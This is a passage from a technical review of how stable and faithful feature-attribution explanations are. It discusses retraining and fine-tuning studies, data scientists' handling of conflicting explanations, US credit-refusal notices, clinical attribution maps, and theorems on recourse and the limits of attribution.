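Another option is conditional removal. Lin and colleagues and Miroshnikov and colleagues proved that it keeps Shapley values close when two models make similar predictions. Caraker and colleagues proved that the ranking can still flip if the features play the same role. Both results hold because a small change is enough to reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Caraker and colleagues don't establish how often such flips happen in their experiments. They tested a mode of the SHAP software that, as they caution, does not calculate exact conditional values. Two of their tables also conflict, giving flip rates of 48% and zero for the same correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in effect.

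### Changing the training settings

*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) studied variation that comes mainly from training settings. For each of ten splits of the breast cancer data, Bensmail trained a logistic regression 1,000 times and recorded the average absolute SHAP values. The training algorithm was deterministic, so changing the seed had no effect. With a fixed penalty on large weights, all the explanations fell into one cluster. When the penalty varied over a wide range, they fell into two clusters in every split, while average accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.6%. Multiple clusters also appeared in synthetic data with uncorrelated features, so correlation is not their only source.

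Bensmail interprets the clusters as distinct ways of reaching the same predictions, but the clustering procedure could create them by itself. As the paper describes it, the procedure subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales the result to length 1. If the explanations lie along a straight line, all that remains is which side of the average each one is on. For example, positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, with an average of 3, become −1, −1, 1 and 1, so an even spread turns into two tight clusters. Something similar may have happened in this experiment, because the explanations lay along a smooth arc as the penalty changed.

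Bensmail also found that the average explanation fell in a sparse region between the clusters. This would happen whenever explanations lie along a curved arc, with or without two mechanisms. Averaging can still mislead, because the average explanation may not resemble the explanation from any trained model.

The reported penalties span almost the whole range in each cluster, with similar averages. This is puzzling because each setting has exactly one best logistic regression, so along a smooth arc one cluster should contain mostly strong penalties and the other mostly weak ones. Bensmail takes the overlap as evidence that the penalty does not explain the clusters, but the same pattern would appear if penalties were recorded for the wrong runs.

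The models also disagreed about individual tumours more than you would expect from their accuracy. In one split, the models chosen to represent the two clusters differed by more than 0.1 in the predicted probability of cancer for 76 of about 171 test cases. For one tumour, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.04, so correct attributions for it should differ between the two models. The random forest experiments varied the settings and the seeds together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

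### Retraining after the data change

An explanation can legitimately change when the data change. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, adding 5% noise each round. The feature ranking's rank correlation with the first one fell to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50. They advise against comparing rankings from distant rounds without checking for instability.

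The experiment doesn't show whether the rankings changed because the data had changed or because training is unstable. The researchers would have needed to retrain equally often on unchanged data to tell. They attribute the recovery at the end to the noise levelling off, but there was only one sequence, so the recovery may be chance.

An engineer can separate the effect of new data from the variation between training runs by training several models on the old data and several on the new. Suppose the gap between two features' attributions averages 0.05 on the old data and −0.05 on the new. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.01, the new data changed what the models learn. If it is 0.20, a few models from each group are not enough to support that conclusion.

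### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts every run from the same pretrained network, so explanations may differ less between runs. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on the sentiment of film reviews. They ranked words by how much attention each received and found that 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. With only five models, a pair crosses their 10% threshold if just one model orders it differently from the others. When they instead added random noise to the attention weights, 88% of pairs were unstable, but no training run produced those weights, so this result is a poor guide to what fine-tuning does.

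Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They first trained only the final layer of each network, then the whole network. For 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, they compared the attribution maps from before and after full training. They produced the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two deterministic variants of Grad-CAM.

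Their main measure is overlap, the area marked in both maps divided by the area marked in either. They also report the correlation between the two maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

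When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. The networks and images were the same for both methods, so the difference must come from the methods, and stability does not depend on the network alone.

The reversal is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Only the top two networks swap, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times. The averages give tuberculosis 53% of the weight, although it makes up 4% of the test images. In the paper's comparison of individual images, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. When each class is compared separately, the top two networks swap only for pneumonia.

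The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of method. ResNet50V2 is the most stable network under both methods when stability is measured by correlation. Overlap also depends on how much of the picture a map marks. Two unrelated regions have an expected overlap of about 0.67 if each covers 80% of the picture, but about 0.18 if each covers 30%. Some of the difference between the methods may therefore come from the size of the regions they mark.

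The networks changed between the two stages, so a low overlap does not necessarily mean the attribution method is at fault. InceptionV3's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.77 to 0.97, and an attribution that stayed the same could have missed what the network learned.

Elangovan and Ting suggest that DenseNet201's dense connections make its maps agree across methods, and they recommend favouring such networks where explanations matter. They report no repeated training runs, so the differences may come from the three particular trained networks rather than their designs. Fine-tuning each design several times and applying both methods to every copy would show how much of the variation comes from the design, the training run and the method. Adding a method outside the Grad-CAM family, such as Shapley values, would test whether the reversal extends beyond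 these two closely related methods.

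## Practitioners, lenders and clinics

An engineer who can retrain a model fifty times can find out why its attributions vary, but most people who rely on attributions see only one or two and have to decide what to believe. Surveys and user studies describe how they decide, and US lending law sets rules for the reasons lenders give applicants.

### How data scientists choose between conflicting attributions

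Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. They rarely compared raw scores, because scores from different methods mean different things. They considered two explanations to be in conflict when the top features differed, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

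Two attribution methods can disagree even when each is stable. For the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(0.1, 2)$, the gradient is $(3, 1)$, which ranks $x_1$ first. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(0.3, 2)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. Both answers are correct and the same on every run, and a small change in the input barely alters either.

Two methods can also agree and both be unstable. For the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient and the gradient times the input both give all the credit to $x_1$ at $(1.00, 0.99)$ and all of it to $x_2$ at $(0.99, 1.00)$. A data scientist who ran both methods as a check would see them agree exactly at each point and miss the jump in credit from one point to the other.

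Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is probably because, as in the linear example, the gradient and SmoothGrad report slopes, while gradient times input multiplies slopes by the feature's value and Integrated Gradients multiplies them by its distance from a baseline.

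Sampling noise probably explains little of this disagreement. The researchers increased the number of samples until the scores settled, and on COMPAS they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features. But they judged this by Euclidean distance, which can miss changes in rank. Some of their agreement figures also need a baseline, because they compared the top five of seven COMPAS features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average.

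In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it disagreed with another method, compared with 7% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when looking for faults, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected fault is likely to look wrong.

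Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The 86% of responses that the paper says described arbitrary heuristics or no solution therefore came from 12 people.

These answers show how people cope with conflicting attributions but not what causes the conflicts, a question Krishna and colleagues leave to future research. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. That could spare data scientists some difficult choices, but methods that agree may still all be unstable.

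### Showing uncertainty or suppressing it

Hwang and colleagues recommended reporting how much SHAP scores vary between runs, which helps only if people can use the information. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested a similar idea with uncertainty from the input. Participants played inspectors deciding whether to accept or reject wines. A model predicted each wine's quality from five chemical readings, and LIME divided the predicted score among them. The readings for alcohol and vinegar taint contained measurement error, which made their attributions uncertain.

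One display added a range to each attribution, such as ±1.0. Another suppressed the uncertainty by adding a penalty to LIME's regression, which shrank the attributions of the unreliable readings and moved credit to the others. In one example, alcohol's score fell from 2.5 to 1.3, while the score for sulphites, which had no measurement error, rose from 0.9 to 1.4. As with Tikhonov regularization, the attribution became steadier but more biased. The wine model hadn't changed, so it still relied on alcohol as much as before.

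The analysis covered 131 people, who each judged 15 wines with each of two displays. Adding ranges slowed them from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds per wine and did not significantly change their accuracy or trust. Suppression raised the number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15 without slowing them down. It also raised their average trust rating from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" that the system is trustworthy and 2 means "agree".

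The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the model's prediction fell on the correct side of the accept-or-reject threshold for every wine. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 15 out of 15, so any display that made people follow it more would have appeared to improve their judgement. The experiment can't show whether suppression would also lead people to follow a wrong prediction.

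The higher trust may not come from the attributions either, because the suppressed display also changed the wine's total score and narrowed the range around it. In interviews with 12 other people, one participant felt more confident because the total score looked less uncertain.

Another interviewee used a range to defend a prior belief. This person expected low vinegar taint to improve a wine, but the attribution was −0.1. Because the range was ±1.0, the true value could have been positive, so the interviewee added one point to their estimate of the wine's quality. When shown ranges in the main experiment, people who were less comfortable with uncertainty departed from the model's score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the others.

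People might react differently to a range that comes from LIME's random seed because, unlike measurement error, variation between seeds is a reason to doubt only the explanation and not the wine's score.

### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant an adverse action notice with the main reasons or an explanation that they can ask for them. The rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The comment advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

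Telling an applicant that their score was too low isn't enough under Regulation B, as quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB withdrew that circular in 2025, and amendments to the regulation took effect in July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Neither change removed the notice requirements, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

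The official interpretation doesn't require the reasons to stay the same when a lender retrains its model or when an applicant's record changes slightly. It also doesn't require a single way of choosing them. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed or among all applicants, or use another method that gives substantially similar results to either.

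Those two comparisons can give different reasons for the same applicant and model. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit card use and 30 for credit history. People who just passed average 30 and 45, so the larger shortfall is in credit history. If all applicants average 45 and 40, the larger shortfall against that average is in card use. A notice giving either reason would follow an approved method.

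Points are easy to compare in a simple scorecard, where each factor adds to the total separately. For more complex models, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure based on Shapley values in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They compare the refused applicant with a reference profile that the lender would accept, then divide the whole difference in predicted risk among the features. The features that contribute most become the stated reasons for the refusal.

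The procedure has no random step once the lender has fixed the reference, so running it twice on the same applicant and model gives the same reasons. But the lender still has to make several choices that can change the reasons.

In their example, Nair and colleagues used a reference profile with a predicted default risk of 1.6%, although the lender would accept anyone with a risk of up to 25%. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference much closer to the approval cutoff, because a notice should show applicants where they fell short of approval.

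Even then, the lender has to decide which near-passing applicants to use for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), Sudjianto, who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed it for only 7%.

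The next table shows one applicant, whom they picked because the change was unusually large. Contributions are in log-odds, and "card borrowing" covers the applicant's balance, limit and share of the limit in use.

| | Applicant | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts at least 90 days late | 1 | 0.10 on average | 0.40 on average |
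| Contribution of late payments | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | | −0.07 | 1.14 |

Everyone in the similar group had also paid late at some point, so late payments no longer set the applicant apart, but its members used much less of their available credit than the applicant did. Each contribution is correct for its own comparison. Some of the 32% may be sampling noise, because a second random group of 50 could also give different reasons.

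Choosing similar people for comparison can make the reasons less stable in another way, because a slight change in the applicant's record may change which 50 people the lender selects. Conditional removal has the same weakness.

**Joint effects.** Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the card use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the file overstated the applicant's card use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

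Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the rules and purposes of the notices don't settle how to treat joint effects.

**Grouping.** Nair and colleagues recommend treating strongly correlated features as one factor, because switching them separately creates applicants unlike any real ones. In one example, three measures of late payment contributed 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference in risk, and the age of the applicant's credit history contributed 26%. A notice with four reasons would have named late payment three times. After they grouped the features, late payment contributed 76% and credit age 30%, with small negative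 contributions from other groups. Credit age's contribution rose from 1.57 to 1.79 in log-odds, although the model, applicant and reference stayed the same.

The model can also cause the reasons to change. Nair and colleagues recommend continuous models instead of decision trees, whose predictions jump at each split. But a continuous model can still rise so steeply that a difference of a few dollars changes its prediction almost as much as a jump would.

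These studies offer little evidence from real refusals. Nair and colleagues used simulated customers. Sudjianto and Burakov also used real credit records, but they set the cutoff themselves, so no lender had refused their "declined" applicants under that rule. The 32% shows that the choice of reference can matter a great deal, but it isn't an estimate of how many notices in use would change.

### Maps from two visits to a clinic

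A doctor may use an attribution to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, which Shanklin and colleagues give as a case where faithfulness matters. The doctor may also compare a patient's new attribution map with one from an earlier visit. The marked region may have moved because the disease changed, but Repetto and colleagues found that image compression can also alter a map, and so could an update to the network between visits.

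A hospital that keeps its old scans can separate some of these causes. If the updated network marks a different region on the old scan than the previous version did, the update contributed to the change. The hospital can also run the same network on slightly compressed copies of one scan to see how much movement to expect when the patient's condition is the same.

Neither check shows whether the movement matters to a diagnosis. Elangovan and Ting compared chest X-ray networks and found that which one was most stable depended on the attribution method, but they too measured the overlap between maps, not doctors' decisions. A version of the wine experiment with doctors and scans could measure those decisions. It would need to include scans that the network gets wrong, to show whether steadier maps make doctors more likely to catch the errors or to accept them.

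## When stable explanations should be demanded

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a general requirement for interpretability that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Whether to demand this depends on what the explanation is for.

### The general demand

One argument for demanding stable explanations is fairness. If two applicants have nearly the same record, and a lender tells one to reduce card borrowing and the other to build a longer credit history, both can reasonably ask how they differed.

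A second argument is that people can't check an explanation that changes for no visible reason. Hancox-Li (2020) points out in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that all measurements have finite precision. If rounding an applicant's income changes the explanation but not the decision, someone who sees only the model's outputs has no obvious way to tell which explanation is right.

The main objection to demanding stable explanations is that the model may really treat two similar cases differently. *ExSum* (2022) states that "robustness generally conflicts with correctness" and gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature exceeds 3. Suppose the tree then uses income on one side of the threshold and savings on the other. Applicants at 2.99 and 3.01 face different rules, so a correct explanation has to change between them. A smooth explanation would blend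 the rules and hide the jump. *ExSum* accepts that erratic models are harder to understand, but that is a reason to want a different model rather than a smoother explanation.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases. A case includes the output as well as the input. Suppose an invisible change to a picture flips a network's prediction. A method that compares only the inputs would explain both pictures in the same way and hide the network's vulnerability. The second requirement also rules out a method that gives every case the same explanation. But the user still has to decide which cases count as similar, and Schuster and Boge leave that to the context.

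### Advice that has to flip

Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that an attribution cannot always offer recourse and also change continuously with the input.

Let $\delta$ be the furthest a person can move their features, and let $u(x, y)$ be the benefit of moving from $x$ to $y$. The person needs a benefit of at least $\tau$. $T(x)$ is the set of points within reach that provide it. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, wherever $T(x)$ is not empty,

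$$\phi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and } y \in T(x)$$

The attribution must point towards a change that helps. This requirement is lenient because the attribution can have any length and point in any helpful direction, and where no change helps, it can be anything.

Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x^2$, and a person who can move $x$ by up to 1 needs the output to rise by at least 0.5. From $x = 0.5$, moving right to 1.5 raises the output from 0.25 to 2.25, but no allowed move to the left helps. From $x = -0.5$, only moving left helps. From any point between −0.25 and 0.25, the person can succeed in either direction.

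A recourse-sensitive attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A zero attribution gives no direction, although the person has a helpful move at every point in that interval. No attribution method can be both recourse-sensitive and continuous for this model. The gradient, $2x$, fails at $x = 0$. SmoothGrad also returns $2x$ at every noise level, so it fails there too.

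The general theorem holds for any $\delta > 0$ and any $\tau$, under these conditions:

- The benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the move.
- There are two output values, $z_1$ and $z_2$, such that going from $z_1$ to $z_2$ is enough for the person and staying at $z_1$ is not.
- The person can change every feature, or at most $k$ of them, or can move only in certain directions.
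- The possible inputs include a straight segment longer than $\delta$, and the constraints allow movement both ways along it.

There is then a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The proof uses a model whose output is $z_1$ in the middle of the segment and $z_2$ towards both ends.

The theorem does not cover every model. For changes to a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues worked out exactly when the conflict arises. In the example, it disappears if the person can move $x$ by only 0.5. Moving left then helps only when $x$ is at or below −0.25, and moving right only when it is at or above 0.25. Neither move helps in between, so the attribution can pass through zero there. The ordinary gradient therefore meets both requirements. The model and the goal are the same as before, so the conflict depends partly on how much people can change.

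The authors expect to find it in most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks, but they did not measure how often it affects real users. Their example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background, measured as the squared difference in average brightness. If the two are equally bright, the user could either lighten or darken the background, but the gradient is zero for every pixel. One version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive attribution. Following it would brighten the whole picture and leave the contrast unchanged.

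Failing at zero matters even if the gradient of $x^2$ gives useful advice everywhere else. People at −0.0001 and 0.0001 get opposite advice, although their gradients differ by only 0.0004. The gradient is continuous, but the direction a person would follow depends on its sign, which changes abruptly at zero.

### Ways around the theorem

Some explanations are discontinuous. A counterfactual explanation names the nearest input that would get the desired decision, so it provides recourse whenever recourse exists. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle. The nearest way out is straight outwards, so people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice. The nearest way out is unique everywhere except at the centre, but everyone close to the centre has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

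Restricting the model can remove the conflict. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, every refused person has a single nearest accepted point. Fokkema and colleagues prove that an attribution pointing from the person's input to that point is recourse sensitive and continuous. If the input shifts, the recommended change also shifts by no more than the same distance. Linear classifiers meet the convexity condition, but most neural networks do not.

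*ElliCE* (2026) applies the same geometry to retraining. It looks for changes that every model in a family of nearly equally accurate ones would accept, so the advice still works if the lender switches from one of them to another. For linear models, the inputs that the whole family accepts form a convex set, so the advice also changes little when the record changes slightly.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest changing what the explanation contains. It could use more abstract features, such as "increase $x^2$" in the $x^2$ example, which is correct everywhere but still leaves the person to choose a direction. It could also return every useful direction as a set. In the first version of the example, the set is {left} below −0.25, {left, right} in the middle and {right} above 0.25. The set still changes abruptly, but people at −0.26 and −0.24 share an option, and crossing a threshold never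 simply reverses the advice.

### Stable scores that do not answer the question

Even a perfectly stable score can be useless for recourse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a baseline. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method's score for each feature depends only on that feature's function.

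Consider two models with one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x \le 0.75 \\ 3 - 2x & x > 0.75 \end{cases}$$

Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of $f_A$ and lowers that of $f_B$. The scores are also stable, since near the input they change by at most twice as much as the input does.

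The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user relies on the score to decide which of two behaviours a model has near the input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out. Both are worst cases over the possible models. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

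Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for each, so using the score is not guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models that contains certain piecewise linear functions, as classes of ReLU networks generally do. For any local behaviour and any score, such a class contains a model with both.

Fokkema and colleagues' theorem covers every attribution method, but the conflict with continuity that it describes arises where the useful direction switches. Bilodeau and colleagues' newer theorem applies at every input, but not to the gradient, because the gradient correctly identifies a model's response to sufficiently small changes.

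Worst cases may be rare among trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and concluded that the score has the wrong sign for a quarter to a half of them. For $n = 2$ and a baseline with mean zero and mean square 0.75, the share is 31%. But their stated conditions also allow a baseline with a single point at 0.8, for which the share is only about 2%, so the result seems to hold only if the baseline has mean zero.

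Their experiments are better evidence. They trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions showed which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests used single pixels, which few users care about, so they are weaker evidence about whole regions.

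Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be doing. Gradients are uninformative in this sense if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be low. A bound on curvature limits both how much the gradient can change as the input moves and how large its prediction errors can be. If the Hessian's norm is at most $K$, the gradient predicts the output after a step of length $s$ to within $Ks^2/2$, which is 0.01 for $K = 2$ and $s = 0.1$. Low curvature in the model therefore makes the gradient both stable and informative. Smoothing the attribution of a highly curved model makes it stable but doesn't guarantee small prediction errors.

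### Which changes matter for which purpose

No purpose is served by scores that depend on the method's random seed. The purposes differ on other changes.

| Purpose | The explanation should stay the same when | It should change when |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in a model | the input changes in ways that do not affect the model's behaviour | the model's behaviour changes, however abruptly |
| Giving recourse | the record contains small errors, or the lender retrains the model before the person reapplies | a different move becomes necessary |
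| Justifying a decision | details change that played no part in the decision | the model relied on different factors |
| Learning about the world | researchers retrain the model, use another kind of model or measure the data again | the relationship in the world changes |

An engineer looking for a fault needs to see erratic behaviour, which smoothing would hide. Hancox-Li adds that engineers use explanations to decide which features to build or what data to collect next. Those decisions rely on patterns in the data, so the explanations behind them should also hold across retrained models.

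A low SHAP score is not reliable evidence that a network ignores a watermark. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the watermark and querying the network again. For ten watermark pixels and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

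**Giving recourse.** The advice should change when the action that would help changes, even if the change is abrupt. Fokkema and colleagues say that recourse should take priority over stability here, because advice that doesn't work defeats its main purpose.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested how often lists of important features would help refused applicants. They trained a logistic regression on home-equity credit data and listed the four highest-scoring features for each refusal. In 77% of SHAP's lists and 93% of LIME's, no listed feature could change the decision by itself. Much of this was unavoidable, because 22% of refused applicants could not change the decision at all and 37% needed to change several features together. Among the 41% who could succeed by changing one feature, SHAP listed such a feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

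Cheon and colleagues instead score each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Even with these scores, people may need to know how much to change a feature. In another dataset, a model refused an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. A notice that named credit use would have been stable and accurate, but the applicant could have followed it by cutting their use to 55% and still been refused.

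People also rarely carry out advice exactly, so someone who aims just past the approval threshold may fall short. A safer target takes more effort, a trade-off that *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) describes. Sometimes no advice is sure to work. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026), the data leave open which of two features causes the other, and a person can change only one of them. If that feature is the cause, changing it may also alter the other and win approval. If it is the effect, the other feature stays as it was, and the person may have no way to succeed.

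**Justifying a decision.** A lender should report the factors its own model used, even if an equally good model would have used others. US credit notices must do this. Hancox-Li argues that this can still mislead non-experts, because they tend to read an explanation as a justification. An applicant might want to know if a hundred equally accurate models would have produced different reasons.

A company could also exploit this by choosing whichever of those models has the most acceptable explanation. Hancox-Li cites a study of the COMPAS data in which, among equally accurate models, those that relied less on race relied more on criminal history. In another study, people preferred explanations that left out race and gender, although all the explanations matched the same model about equally well. Requiring each explanation to be stable would not prevent a company from choosing a model this way,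 but requiring it to disclose the range of reasons across good models might, if an auditor could check that it had not left any out.

Stability matters most when researchers use models to learn about the world, because the individual model is only a means to that end. Hancox-Li borrows an argument from the philosophy of science. If three independent methods each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But retrained models usually share their training data, so their errors are not independent. If every X-ray from a tuberculosis ward has the same label in the corner, every model may learn to use the label, and its importance will be stable across models. Researchers need data from another hospital to find the mistake.

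### Whether stability is evidence of faithfulness

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that robust explanations should help researchers find faithful ones. In its hypothetical example, a neuron controls a translation model's choice of the masculine form for "doctor". If every doctor in the training data is male, the neuron could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both interpretations fit all similar data, so researchers need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs to tell them apart.

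Lee and colleagues accept that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient. The example of $f_A$ and $f_B$ supports the claim that it is not sufficient, since a stable score of 1 could not distinguish a rising output from a falling one. Reproducibility is necessary across random seeds, because if two runs on the same model and input disagree about the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. It is not necessary across every small change to the input. For $f(x) = x^2$, a faithful explanation of which moves help has to change abruptly.

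Their argument is more convincing if it concerns stable claims instead of stable scores. The claim "This neuron responds to men" can remain true in every sentence even if the neuron's activation varies between sentences. Neither theorem rules out such claims, and researchers can test them on new data.

Faithfulness, too, can mean more than one thing. Shanklin and colleagues compared three common tests: how well the scores predict changes in the output, whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, and whether the prediction falls without them. They proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A stable explanation could therefore pass one test and fail another, so the user has to choose the test that fits the purpose.

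### Alternatives to one stable vector

An engineer can report what varies in an attribution instead of forcing it to be stable. If the weights of two collinear features switch between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ on retraining, reporting a range for each feature is more honest than reporting an average.

Both ranges run from 0 to 1, so no single ranking is reliable. But a reader who sees the ranges separately could think that both weights can be 0 at once, although they always add up to 1. Listing a few of the actual attributions would avoid that misunderstanding. Caraker and colleagues provide a template for disclosing this kind of instability.

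Grouping the two features gives a combined weight of 1 every time. This may be the best answer for a researcher who wants to know whether the shared information matters. It is less useful to an applicant who can change only one of the features, or to an auditor checking whether a model uses a legally protected one, because they need each feature's weight in the deployed model.

Stating the smoothing scale takes almost no effort. A label such as "average slope for income changes of about \$1,000" shows what the score measures, and someone considering a change of \$10 or \$10,000 can see that it may not apply. But stating the scale doesn't help with collinear features, or with a person at $x = 0$ in the $x^2$ example. For recourse, a list of changes that would help, with the required amounts, would be better.

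A system can also withhold explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes avoiding unreliable explanations by rejecting them when epistemic uncertainty is high, meaning that the model has learned too little about similar cases to be reliable. To avoid giving people false hope, Cheon and colleagues would withhold lists of features from those who cannot change the decision, and alert the developers or regulators instead.

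Withholding an explanation because the model is uncertain or the decision is fixed can disadvantage the people affected. Someone with an unusual record is more likely to face an uncertain model, and so to get no explanation. Someone facing a fixed decision may still want to know the reasons for it, for example to find an error in their file. US lenders have to give reasons for a refusal in either case. If a model is too uncertain to explain its prediction reliably, the lender could have a person review the application before refusing it.
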